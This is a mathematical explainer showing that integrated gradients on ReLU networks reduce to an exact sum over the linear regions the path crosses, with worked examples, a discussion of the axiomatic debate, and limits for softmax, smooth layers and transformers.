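# Integrated gradients in ReLU networks as an exact sum over linear regions

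## What are integrated gradients, and what is a region of a ReLU network?

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining one output of a neural network in terms of the inputs that produced it. For an image classifier, it assigns each pixel of a photograph a signed number, which is that pixel's share of the classifier's score for some label. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to image recognition, the grading of diabetic eye disease, question classification, translation and the screening of molecules. The method works by averaging the network's gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input changes.

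ReLU networks consist of affine layers (weighted sums plus a constant) and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Their gradient is constant over pieces of the input space and can change abruptly from one piece to the next.

### Dividing up a change in the output

Let f be a function that takes n input features and returns one number. For a classifier, that number can be a probability or a logit, the class score before a softmax or sigmoid turns it into a probability. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote their definitions for an output between 0 and 1. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit. The logit is more convenient for ReLU networks because it is a piecewise linear function of the input, and applying a softmax would lose that property.

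An attribution also requires a baseline x' to compare the input x with. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of whatever the explanation is about, such as a black image for an object classifier. The task is to divide f(x) − f(x') among the n features.

For an affine function f(x) = w·x + b, the difference is the sum of the terms wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), so each feature's share is its coefficient times its change from the baseline. A network has no fixed coefficients, and the natural substitute is the gradient at x. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this can fail using the one-unit network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output increases from 0 to 1 with slope 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. Since x is the only feature, it should get all the credit for the increase. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so any attribution proportional to it is also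 zero.

Integrated gradients therefore uses the gradient at every point between the two inputs. The path is the straight line x' + α(x − x'), with α running from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input), and the attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) dα.

The attribution to feature i is the average of the i-th entry of the gradient along the path, multiplied by the distance that feature i moved. In the one-unit example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, as it should be.

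The attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the second feature receives all of the attribution, because the first has the same value in the baseline and the input. Both results are correct for their baselines, so choosing a baseline is a separate problem.

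Why this formula and not some other average? Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle the matter. A common test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the network's score falls, but the score may fall simply because the network never met such damaged pictures in training. They argued from axioms instead, meaning properties that any reasonable attribution should have:

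- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x').
- Sensitivity: if x and x' differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, often called dummy, gives zero to any feature on which f does not depend.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, however differently their layers are arranged.

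*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves most of these in a line each. Linearity holds because differentiation and integration are both linear, and implementation invariance holds because the formula depends on f only through its gradient. Completeness holds because, by the chain rule, the terms (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ at each point of the path sum to the derivative of f with respect to α. The integral of that derivative from 0 to 1 is the output at the end of the path minus the output at the start.

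Sarpong and Commey derive sensitivity from completeness alone, arguing that if only one feature differs from the baseline, the total attribution must go to that feature. But a method could satisfy completeness and still assign the total to a feature that didn't change. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the step works for integrated gradients because the factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) gives every unchanged feature an attribution of zero.

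### Cost sharing and the uniqueness claim

Economists had the formula decades earlier. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the underlying theory in a 1974 book on games with a continuum of players, and Sundararajan and colleagues credit them. *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (Samet and Tauman, 1982) describes the price rule for a firm that makes several goods under one joint cost function. As the firm scales up production from nothing to the final quantities, keeping the goods in constant proportion, each good's marginal cost can change. The good's price is the uniform average of its marginal costs along this path. This price times the quantity produced equals IGᵢ with a baseline of zero.

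The rule was first applied to telephone bills. According to the survey chapter *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Billera, Heath and Raanan used it in 1978 to set rates that would share the cost of a telephone service fairly among its users. Cornell University adopted the rule for its internal billing.

Borrowing from economics also led to a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that their axioms single out integrated gradients. One of the two steps in their argument was that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some route from x' to x, satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance. They based this step on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues found the claim about path methods false as stated. Friedman's theorem covers cost functions that never decrease and cost shares that are never negative,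 so it does not carry over to networks, whose output can fall as well as rise.

Their counterexample is a path on which some feature reverses direction before reaching its final value. Such a path satisfies all four axioms, yet it can give a negative attribution even when f never decreases as any feature increases. Friedman's theorem is about monotone paths, on which each feature moves in only one direction, and no average over monotone paths can give a negative attribution for such an f.

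Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if f does not decrease along any monotone path from x' to x. Samet and Tauman had already used a similar positivity axiom for prices. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly the averages over monotone paths, at least for functions with a continuous gradient. For ReLU networks, the result also requires that almost none of these paths has a stretch lying on the function's kinks.

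That family is still large and includes the Shapley value, which switches features one at a time from baseline to input and averages over every possible order. For min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line between them. The Shapley value attributes half to each feature, because whichever feature switches last produces the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

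The remaining step of the 2017 argument was meant to use symmetry to single out the straight line from all other single paths. Symmetry requires that two features receive equal attributions if they play interchangeable roles in f and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows that this is not enough. The condition applies only when those values coincide, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others without breaking any rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, among monotone path methods, the straight line is singled out if attributions must also stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change. They also give several other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients.

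The dispute weakens the idea that the straight line follows from a few requirements everyone must accept, but it does not affect the formula or its completeness.

### Regions, boundaries and activation patterns

A ReLU is on when its input is positive, and it then returns the input unchanged. Otherwise it is off and returns zero. This is equivalent to multiplying the input by 1 or 0, so Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write the layer ReLU(Wh + b) as D(Wh + b), where h is the vector entering the layer and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off.

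D depends on the input, since different inputs turn on different units, and all the nonlinearity of the network sits in that dependence. Fix the list of units that are on and D becomes an ordinary constant matrix. A network with two hidden layers and a single logit, whose output weights form the row w₃, is then

f(x) = w₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out the brackets gives

f(x) = (w₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (w₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + w₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

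The first bracket is a row of n numbers, w, and the second is a single number, b, so the network reduces to f(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w, which depends on x only through which units are on. With more layers, the products are longer but the argument is the same.

An input's activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are on and off. A region is a connected set of inputs that share one activation pattern. A boundary is the set of inputs at which some ReLU's input is exactly zero. In the one-unit example, the ReLU's input is 1 − x. The unit is on for x below 1, where f(x) = x, and off for x above 1, where f(x) = 1. There are two regions, and the boundary between them is the point x = 1.

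*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that several non-equivalent definitions of a linear region are in use. Some papers define a region by the function, as the largest connected set on which f is given by one affine formula, and others define it by the activation pattern. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes a case where the two definitions give different regions. If an entire layer is off, the units before it can switch on and off without affecting the output, so neighbouring regions with different patterns share one affine function. The pattern-based definition can therefore divide the input space more finely than the function-based one. This does not change integrated gradients, because splitting a stretch of constant gradient in two leaves its integral unchanged.

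*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the set of inputs with a given pattern is also convex. Once the pattern is fixed, the input to every ReLU is an affine function of x, so "this unit is on" and "this unit is off" are both linear inequalities in x. Each inequality defines a half-space, and an intersection of half-spaces is convex. The set is therefore connected without any further condition, and a straight path that leaves a region never returns to it.

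Boundaries have a less regular shape. The boundary of a first-layer unit is a hyperplane, but the boundary of a deeper unit can fold wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier unit, because the affine function that feeds the deeper unit changes there. Huchette and colleagues note that the affine formulas on the two sides of a boundary agree at every point they share, so the output is continuous there. The gradient usually jumps and has no single value at the boundary. Isolated points do not change an integral, so these jumps do not affect the result as long as the path cuts across boundaries and does not run along one.

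The straight line from x' to x therefore passes through a series of regions, and the gradient is constant within each one. The formula for IGᵢ averages the gradient over infinitely many points on the line, so the integral reduces to a sum over these regions, with each region's gradient weighted by the fraction of the line inside it.

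## Why does the integral become a finite sum over regions?

A network with finitely many ReLUs has finitely many activation patterns, and a straight path never returns to a region it has left, so the path from x' to x has finitely many crossing points. These occur at α₁ < α₂ < … < αₘ, with α₀ = 0 and αₘ₊₁ = 1 at the ends of the path. Between αₖ and αₖ₊₁, the path stays inside one region, where the gradient is a constant wₖ.

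Cutting the integral at the crossing points leaves m + 1 integrals of constants, and the integral of a constant is the constant times the length of the interval. So

IGᵢ = Σₖ (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) wₖᵢ, with k running from 0 to m.

Each term is a segment contribution, the gradient on that segment multiplied by the distance feature i moves along it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur published this sum in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). They cut the line wherever the input to some ReLU changes sign, take the gradient at the midpoint of each piece, multiply it by the change in the feature over that piece, and add up the results. Any other interior point would give the same result, because the gradient is constant within each piece. Earlier users of integrated gradients had only approximated the integral for complex networks. The rearrangements of the sum that follow, and the numbers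 calculated from them, were derived for this report, not taken from their paper.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate how the line is cut with a toy loan network. Its inputs are a person's age and income in thousands of dollars, and its outputs are an approval score, ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3), and a premium, which has its own ReLU. Along the line from age 20 and an income of $30,000 to age 30 and an income of $50,000, the score's ReLU turns on one third of the way and the premium's turns off two thirds of the way.

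Summing over the segments of this partition gives the attributions. The score's gradient is zero on the first third of the line and (−1.7, 1) on the rest. Age receives 2/3 × 10 × (−1.7), or about −11.3, and income receives 2/3 × 20 × 1, or about 13.3. These add up to 2, which equals the score's rise from 0 to 2. The crossing at two thirds adds a segment but doesn't change the score's gradient, so it doesn't affect the score's attributions.

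### A worked example

A slightly larger network has enough crossings to show everything else:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + 4·ReLU(x₂ − 0.75).

For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the path is (2α, α). All three ReLUs are off at the start. ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) turns on at α = 0.25, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) at α = 0.5 and ReLU(x₂ − 0.75) at α = 0.75. These three points divide the path into four segments, and on each segment x₁ grows by 0.5 and x₂ by 0.25.

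| Segment | Gradient | Contribution to x₁ | Contribution to x₂ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | (1, 6) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Whole path | | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The attributions are (0.5, 2), and they add up to f(2, 1) − f(0, 0) = 2.5. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the change in each feature gives (2, 6) instead, which sums to 8, more than three times the actual change in the output.

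The table also contains information that the final attributions lose. Raising x₁ lowers the output between α = 0.25 and α = 0.5, and raises it after α = 0.5. The total of 0.5 for x₁ is a gain of 1 minus a loss of 0.5. A feature with a small attribution may have had little effect along the path, or it may have had large effects in both directions that mostly cancelled. We can distinguish these cases only by looking at the separate segment contributions.

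### The average gradient

The factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

IG = (x − x') ⊙ Σₖ (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ) wₖ.

The sum is now a weighted average of the gradients of the visited regions, because the weights add up to 1. In the example it is (0.25, 2), and multiplying by (2, 1) gives (0.5, 2) again. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) similarly describes integrated gradients on hidden activations as having the structure of gradient times input, with an average over the path in place of the single gradient.

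A region's weight is the share of the path inside it, regardless of the region's overall size or the order in which the path visits regions. A region where the gradient is zero adds nothing to the sum but still takes up weight, which lowers the average gradient. At least in one dimension, a long flat stretch doesn't dilute the attribution, because the longer path also increases the distance that multiplies this average. In the earlier one-unit network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving the input from 2 to 4 halves the average slope from 1/2 to 1/4 and doubles the distance, so the attribution is still 1.

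In integrated gradients, regions off the path have no weight, and outputs enter only through their gradients. By contrast, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, derive a closed formula for ReLU networks that sums over every region of the input cube, weighting the network's output at each region's centre of mass by a user-chosen measure of that region. Their framework requires attributions to be continuous in the outputs, so as one network's outputs approach another's everywhere, its attributions must approach the other's too.

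Integrated gradients lacks that property. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = 100·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.0001) − 100·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.0001) − 0.01.

This function stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but it has a steep ramp where x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, and the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the middle of that ramp. The gradient there is (100, −100), so the attributions are 100 and −100, even though the output is zero along the entire path. A steeper, narrower ramp could make the attributions arbitrarily large. The exact sum is correct here, but the slopes it adds up have almost no effect on the network's outputs anywhere.

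### Completeness segment by segment, and the biases

Completeness for ReLU networks needs only arithmetic. Let pₖ be the point of the path at αₖ, and let the network be wₖ·x + bₖ on the segment from pₖ to pₖ₊₁. Adding that segment's contributions over all features gives

wₖ·(pₖ₊₁ − pₖ) = (wₖ·pₖ₊₁ + bₖ) − (wₖ·pₖ + bₖ) = f(pₖ₊₁) − f(pₖ).

The contributions on each segment sum exactly to the change in output on that segment, as the last column of the table shows. When we add the segments, each intermediate value f(pₖ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only f(x) − f(x'). The intermediate values cancel only because the network is continuous.

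*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, gives nearly the same derivation. It writes the change in output as a sum of slopes, each weighted by the path's "residence time" in a region. Integrated gradients also divides each region's share among the features, a step the paper's derivation does not include.

The constant bₖ, which combines the biases of all the layers, appears twice in the proof with opposite signs, so it cancels. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* gives the formula for it in a network of any depth.

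The biases affect the attributions because they determine where each ReLU switches. Suppose the last term of the worked example were 4·ReLU(x₂ − 0.6) instead of 4·ReLU(x₂ − 0.75). The gradients on the four segments would be the same, but the last crossing would come at α = 0.6 and the steepest segment would be longer. The attribution to x₂ would rise from 2 to 2.6, and the output at (2, 1) from 2.5 to 3.1. Gradient times input would still give (2, 6). In general, moving the crossings can also change their order, and with it the gradients along the path. The exception is the output layer's bias, which feeds no ReLU and so shifts f(x) and f(x') equally, leaving every attribution unchanged.

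### Gradient jumps

The sum can also run over crossings instead of segments. Let g₀ be the gradient at the baseline (just after it, if the baseline lies on a boundary), and let Jₖ be the gradient jump at αₖ, the gradient just after the crossing minus the gradient just before. The gradient on any segment is g₀ plus all the jumps so far. A jump at αₖ therefore affects the rest of the path, which has length 1 − αₖ, and the average gradient becomes g₀ + Σₖ (1 − αₖ)Jₖ. Hence

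IG = (x − x') ⊙ [g₀ + Σₖ (1 − αₖ)Jₖ].

In the example, g₀ is zero and the jumps are (−1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). Weighted by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, they add up to (0.25, 2), the same average as before.

This version assigns the attributions to the units that switched. ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) accounts for (−1.5, 0), ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) for (2, 1) and ReLU(x₂ − 0.75) for (0, 1). Because the example has a single hidden layer and all its units start inactive, each of the three terms of f would receive the same attribution on its own, as linearity requires. In a deeper network, the attributions are harder to divide among units because a unit can switch more than once along the path and its jumps depend on the state of other units.

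For a smooth function the corresponding formula contains the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes from place to place. Integration by parts gives

IG = (x − x') ⊙ [g₀ + ∫₀¹ (1 − α) H(α)(x − x') dα],

where H(α) is the Hessian at the point α of the path. A ReLU network has no curvature inside its regions. As *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation* (2021) puts it, the Hessian of a continuous piecewise linear function is zero everywhere except at the borders of the regions. *Delaunay-Triangulation-Based Learning with Hessian Total-Variation Regularization* (2022) describes what remains at the borders as delta-like, meaning that a finite amount of gradient change sits on a set of zero thickness. The integral over the Hessian then collapses into the sum over jumps. *On variation of gradients of deep neural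 networks* (2018) works with the same differences between adjacent regions and treats them as a stand-in for the second derivative.

The jump J, the difference between the gradients on the two sides of a flat piece of the boundary between two regions, is perpendicular to that piece. The affine functions on the two sides agree at any two points p and q on the piece, so both change by the same amount from p to q, and J·(p − q) = 0. Since this holds for every such pair of points, J is a multiple of the boundary's normal vector n. *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* (2021) also reasons from directions tangent to a boundary, for networks with one hidden layer.

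In the worked example, the boundaries are the lines x₁ = 0.5, x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.75, with normals (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The jumps in the gradient are these normals multiplied by the three units' output weights, −1, 2 and 4. In a deeper network, the multiplier is the derivative of f with respect to the output of the unit that switches, with a minus sign if the unit turns off.

This restriction links the attributions to a plot of the output against α. On each segment the plot is a straight line with slope wₖ·(x − x'). At a crossing the slope changes by Jₖ·(x − x'), which is a multiple of n·(x − x'). Since n·(x − x') is zero only if the path runs parallel to the boundary, the plot must bend wherever the path cuts across a single boundary and the gradient changes. In the example the slopes are 0, −2, 4 and 8, with a bend at each crossing. The plot therefore shows every ordinary crossing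 that affects the attributions, but not how to divide a slope between the features. A slope of 4 could come from the gradient (1, 2) or (2, 0).

The argument can fail where two boundaries meet. For example, f = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) is zero everywhere on the same path from (0, 0) to (2, 1), because both units turn on at α = 0.5 and their contributions cancel after that. But the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (1, −2) at α = 0.5, so the attributions are (1, −1).

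Sotoudeh and Thakur's definition of a partition requires only that the network be affine along the line within each piece. They point out that this fixes the slope in the line's direction but not the entire gradient. Their procedure for ReLU layers also keeps the entire gradient constant within each piece, because it cuts wherever a unit changes sign, even if the output does not bend there. They also describe how to reduce a partition to the smallest one that still describes the outputs. In the example with two cancelling units, doing this before computing integrated gradients would merge the whole path into a single piece and give the wrong attributions, either (0, 0) or (2, −2), depending on which side the gradient is taken from. Both pairs sum to zero, as completeness requires, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

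### How the result differs from the gradient at the input

Counting the jumps back from the input instead of forward from the baseline gives another version of the formula. The gradient on any segment is the gradient g(x) at the input minus all the jumps still to come. A jump at αₖ is missing from the part of the path before it, which has length αₖ, so

IG = (x − x') ⊙ [g(x) − Σₖ αₖJₖ].

The subtracted sum, multiplied by (x − x'), is the difference between gradient times (x − x') and integrated gradients. The two methods agree if the path crosses no boundary or if no crossing changes the gradient. A gradient change of a given size causes a larger discrepancy the closer it occurs to x, because the gradient at x includes the full change but less of the path lies beyond it. In the example, the correction to the gradient is (0.75, 4), and the jump at α = 0.75 contributes 3 of the 4 in the second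 entry. Multiplying the correction by (2, 1) gives (1.5, 4), the difference between (2, 6) for gradient times (x − x') and (0.5, 2) for integrated gradients.

Summed over the features, the correction is 5.5, which is also the size of the constant in the example network's last region, where the network is x₁ + 6x₂ − 5.5. Gradient times input leaves out this constant, so it gives 8 where the output is 2.5. With a baseline of zero, the correction always adds up to the constant of the first region minus the constant of the last. The biases cancel within each segment, but they affect the correction needed when a method relies on a single region's gradient.

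Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, account for the missing constant by attributing part of the output to the biases. They prove that if the network has no biases, f(x) equals gradient times input, summed over the features. For a network with biases, they add each bias multiplied by the gradient of f with respect to it. In the worked example these terms are 0.5, −3 and −3, which sum to the missing −5.5. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) applies this decomposition to the image classifier VGG-16 and shows, layer by layer, how much of the score for the label "gazelle" comes from biases.

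*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) restates the result for each class score and gives ways to compute the constant as a whole, such as subtracting gradient times input from the output, or freezing every ReLU in its current state and passing an input of zeros through the network.

The full-gradient decomposition explains the value f(x) using only the region that contains x, and it has to assign part of that value to biases. Integrated gradients explains the difference f(x) − f(x') and can assign all of it to the input features, but it needs the gradient in every region the path crosses. The two methods agree if the network has no biases and the baseline is zero. In that case, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the input of every ReLU by the same number, so no unit changes sign between the baseline and x. The path therefore stays in one activation pattern, and integrated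 gradients is exactly gradient times input.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a general bound, for smooth functions, on how large the difference can be when there are biases. An attribution method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy equals gradient times (x − x') plus a remainder. If the attributions also change at most in proportion to changes in the outputs, the remainder is at most proportional to the largest size of the Hessian. They conclude that methods satisfying the usual axioms behave much like gradient times input when the function is nearly linear, and they extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks.

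That bound gives little information about integrated gradients on a ReLU network. The steep-ramp example shows that integrated gradients violates the proportionality condition. Smoothing causes a further problem. As the smoothed function approaches the network, the same change in gradient occurs over an ever narrower strip, so the second derivative increases and the bound grows without limit. The sum over jumps gives the remainder exactly. This remainder is finite but not necessarily small. In the worked example it is (−1.5, −4), while the attributions are (0.5, 2).

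## For which outputs, architectures and paths is the sum exact?

The segment sum is exact if the gradient exists along the path and stays constant between crossing points. Whether both conditions hold depends on the output, the network's layers and the path.

### Logits and probabilities

The sum is exact for logits but not for probabilities, because a sigmoid or softmax makes the output nonlinear inside each region. Sotoudeh and Thakur define integrated gradients for an output between 0 and 1, but their proof that the gradient is constant on each piece assumes that ReLUs are the network's only nonlinearities.

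For a single logit f followed by a sigmoid, a small change makes the sum exact for the probability too. Let p = σ(f), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On a segment where the logit has gradient w, the chain rule gives the probability the gradient σ'(f)w. Its size changes along the segment, but the proportions between its entries do not. Let s = w·(x − x') be the slope of the logit against α. Since f changes at the constant rate s, the integral of σ'(f) over the segment is the change in p divided by s. Feature i's contribution is therefore

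(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)wᵢ / s × (p at the end of the segment − p at its start).

If s is zero, the logit and σ'(f) are constant on the segment, so the contribution is (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)wᵢσ'(f). These contributions sum to zero over the features, but they need not be zero individually. In the earlier example with two cancelling units, the logit stayed at 0 along the whole path and its attributions were (1, −1). Since σ'(0) = 1/4, the attributions for the probability are (0.25, −0.25). When s is tiny, the same formula with σ'(f) taken at the segment's midpoint is also safer in floating-point arithmetic, because dividing one tiny difference by another loses digits.

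In the worked example with three ReLUs, the logit at the five segment endpoints is 0, 0, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so the probability is 0.5, 0.5, 0.378, 0.622 and 0.924. On the last segment, the logit's gradient is (1, 6) and the features change in the ratio 2 to 1, so x₁ receives 2/8 of the rise in probability and x₂ receives 6/8. Over all the segments, the attributions sum to about (0.075, 0.349) for the probability and (0.5, 2) for the logit. x₁'s share of the total is therefore 18% for the probability, compared with 20% for the logit.

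Adding 3 to the output bias makes the gap much wider. The logit's attributions don't change, but the path moves to a flatter part of the sigmoid. The probability's attributions become about (0.001, 0.042), which leaves x₁ with less than 3% of the total. The probability's attributions therefore depend on the network's confidence at the baseline, unlike the logit's.

The sigmoid formula is an instance of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's proportionality axiom. The axiom says that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value. They take it from cost sharing, where investors who pool their money divide the return in proportion to what they put in, and they admit that it looks less natural for machine learning. It fits well on a single segment because the sigmoid depends on the terms wᵢxᵢ only through their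 sum. The same derivation works for any other smooth function of a single logit, such as the log-probability.

A softmax over two classes is a sigmoid of the difference between their logits, so the formula still applies. With more classes, the gradient of class c's probability on a segment is

p_c (w_c − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ),

where wⱼ is the gradient of logit j. The proportions between the entries now shift along the segment as the probabilities change. Completeness still gives the total for the segment, but in general there is no comparable formula for each feature's part.

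However, the integrand is smooth inside each segment, so numerical integration works well there. One method, the Gauss–Legendre rule, takes a weighted average of the integrand at m chosen points and is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2m − 1. On the last segment of the worked example, where the exact sigmoid answer is known, the error is 1.1% with one point, 0.25% with two and less than 0.01% with three. Segments where the logits change a lot need more points. The contributions on a segment should add up to the change in probability there, which gives a partial check on whether m was large enough.

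Explaining the difference between two logits avoids the softmax, and in a ReLU network that difference is still piecewise affine. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a difference to study how a language model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The difference also gives zero attribution to a feature that raises every class's logit by the same amount. Such a feature has no effect on the probabilities, but it receives a positive attribution when each logit is explained separately.

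### Which layers keep the sum exact

A composition of piecewise affine functions is piecewise affine, so the sum is exact for any network whose layers, up to the logit, all consist of finitely many affine pieces.

| Layer | What it computes | Exact sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, convolution, average pooling, skip connection | Weighted sums plus constants | Yes |
| Batch normalisation at inference | Scaling and shift by stored constants | Yes |
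| Leaky ReLU | z if z is positive, a small multiple of z otherwise | Yes |
| Max-pooling | The largest value in a window | Yes |
| GELU, SiLU | z times a smooth factor between 0 and 1 | No |
| Layer normalisation, RMSNorm | Division by the spread or size of the current activations | No |
| Gated layer | The product of two activations | No |
| Attention | An average whose weights depend on the current activations | No |

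Sotoudeh and Thakur's procedure handles convolution, batch normalisation and max-pooling as well as ReLUs. For leaky ReLU, the matrix D has the small slope in place of each 0. For max-pooling, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), applying it repeatedly for larger windows. The activation pattern then records which entry of each window is largest, and the path enters a new region when a different entry becomes the largest.

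With batch normalisation, the sum is exact only at inference. During training, the layer divides by statistics of the current batch, which depend on the inputs. If someone leaves the network in training mode and evaluates many points of the path as one batch, each point's gradient also depends on the other points in the batch.

Integrated gradients are still well defined with smooth activations, but the sum requires a gradient that is constant along stretches of the path, which smooth activations don't give. The slope of SiLU, zσ(z), for example, changes continuously with z. Attention and normalisation also make the gradient vary continuously, even in a transformer whose only activation function is ReLU.

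Lundstrom and colleagues prove that a network mixing ReLUs with smooth layers is analytic everywhere except on a set of zero volume. A few integration points per segment would therefore suffice, as with a softmax. But the input to each ReLU varies nonlinearly along the path, so finding its zeros requires a numerical search, which can miss two crossings that lie close together.

### One sublayer of a transformer

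The sum can also be exact for a transformer's MLP sublayer taken on its own, if its activation is ReLU. The sublayer applies an affine map, the ReLUs and a second affine map to a vector h, so it is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The user must choose a baseline vector h' and a scalar to explain, such as one coordinate of the output or the output's dot product with a fixed direction. The segment sum then applies unchanged along the straight line from h' to h in the sublayer's input space.

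The result attributes the sublayer's output to the coordinates of h, not to the words of the prompt. It also can't serve as one stage of an attribution for the full model, because the earlier layers generally turn a straight path through the word embeddings into a curve. The straight path between two values of h may also include points that the sublayer never receives in normal use. This happens in models with RMSNorm before the sublayer, where every h has the same length up to a learned rescaling and the points between two such vectors are shorter.

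The sum is again inexact when the output is one of the model's final logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, Arora and colleagues interpolate each neuron's activation from its value on a contrasting sentence to its value on the original one, and measure how a logit difference responds. They approximate the integral with 10 backward passes because, although the path is straight in activation space, the later layers contain attention, RMSNorm and SiLU.

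They also try RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It freezes the attention weights, the denominators in RMSNorm and the sigmoid factors in SiLU at their values for the actual input, and splits the gradient equally between the factors of a product. This replaces the model with a linear one, whose attributions require no integral. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all their settings, and about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour on the verb task. The comparison used only a 10-step approximation of integrated gradients, so it doesn't show how the exact version would have performed.

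### Exactness from polynomial networks

Changing the network can also make the result exact. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules by updating each node from its neighbours. Its network, PolyGIN, uses the activation z + θz² with a learned θ and replaces normalisation with multiplication by learned constants, so every logit is a polynomial in the input features.

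Each block can at most double the degree, so after L blocks the logit has degree at most 2^L and its partial derivatives have degree at most 2^L − 1. Along a straight path, the integrand is a polynomial in α of at most that degree, so a Gauss–Legendre rule with 2^(L−1) points integrates it exactly. For the four-block network in the experiments, the degree is at most 15, so 8 points are enough, and using them reduced the completeness gap to the level of floating-point rounding.

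The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On four of five benchmarks PolyGIN was less than one percentage point behind a standard network of the same depth, and on the fifth it was slightly ahead. PolyGIN needed longer training on three of the five, including 800 epochs instead of 100 on a dataset of mutagenic molecules. Depth is a bigger obstacle, because the number of points doubles with every block. Ten blocks would need 512 points and twenty would need more than 500,000. Repeated squaring can also make activations very large, and the researchers kept their networks fairly shallow.

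The polynomial method's guarantee, like the one for ReLU networks, covers logits but not softmax probabilities, and it excludes networks with ReLUs. No fixed set of sample points can be exact for all ReLU networks, because the point where the path enters a new region can move between two neighbouring sample points, which changes the integral without changing any sampled gradient. The polynomial method requires a specially built network, but the amount of computation is known in advance. The segment sum works on existing networks, and its computation depends on how many regions the path crosses.

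### Paths that run inside a boundary

Even for a logit of an ordinary ReLU network, the gradient may not exist along the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal at every point on this path. A small increase in x₁ raises the maximum, but a small decrease doesn't change it, so the partial derivative with respect to x₁ doesn't exist anywhere on the path and integrated gradients is undefined.

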